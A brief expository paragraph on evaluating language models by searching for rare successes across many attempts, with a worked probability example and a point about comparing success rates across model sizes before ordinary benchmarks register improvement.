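When models almost always fail at a task, the most practical step is to look for rare successes, which short tests usually miss. A model that solves a problem on average once in 10,000 attempts has about a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 30,000. Running this test on models of several sizes would show whether the success rate is rising long before an ordinary benchmark would, but only if someone has already thought of the right problem to test.
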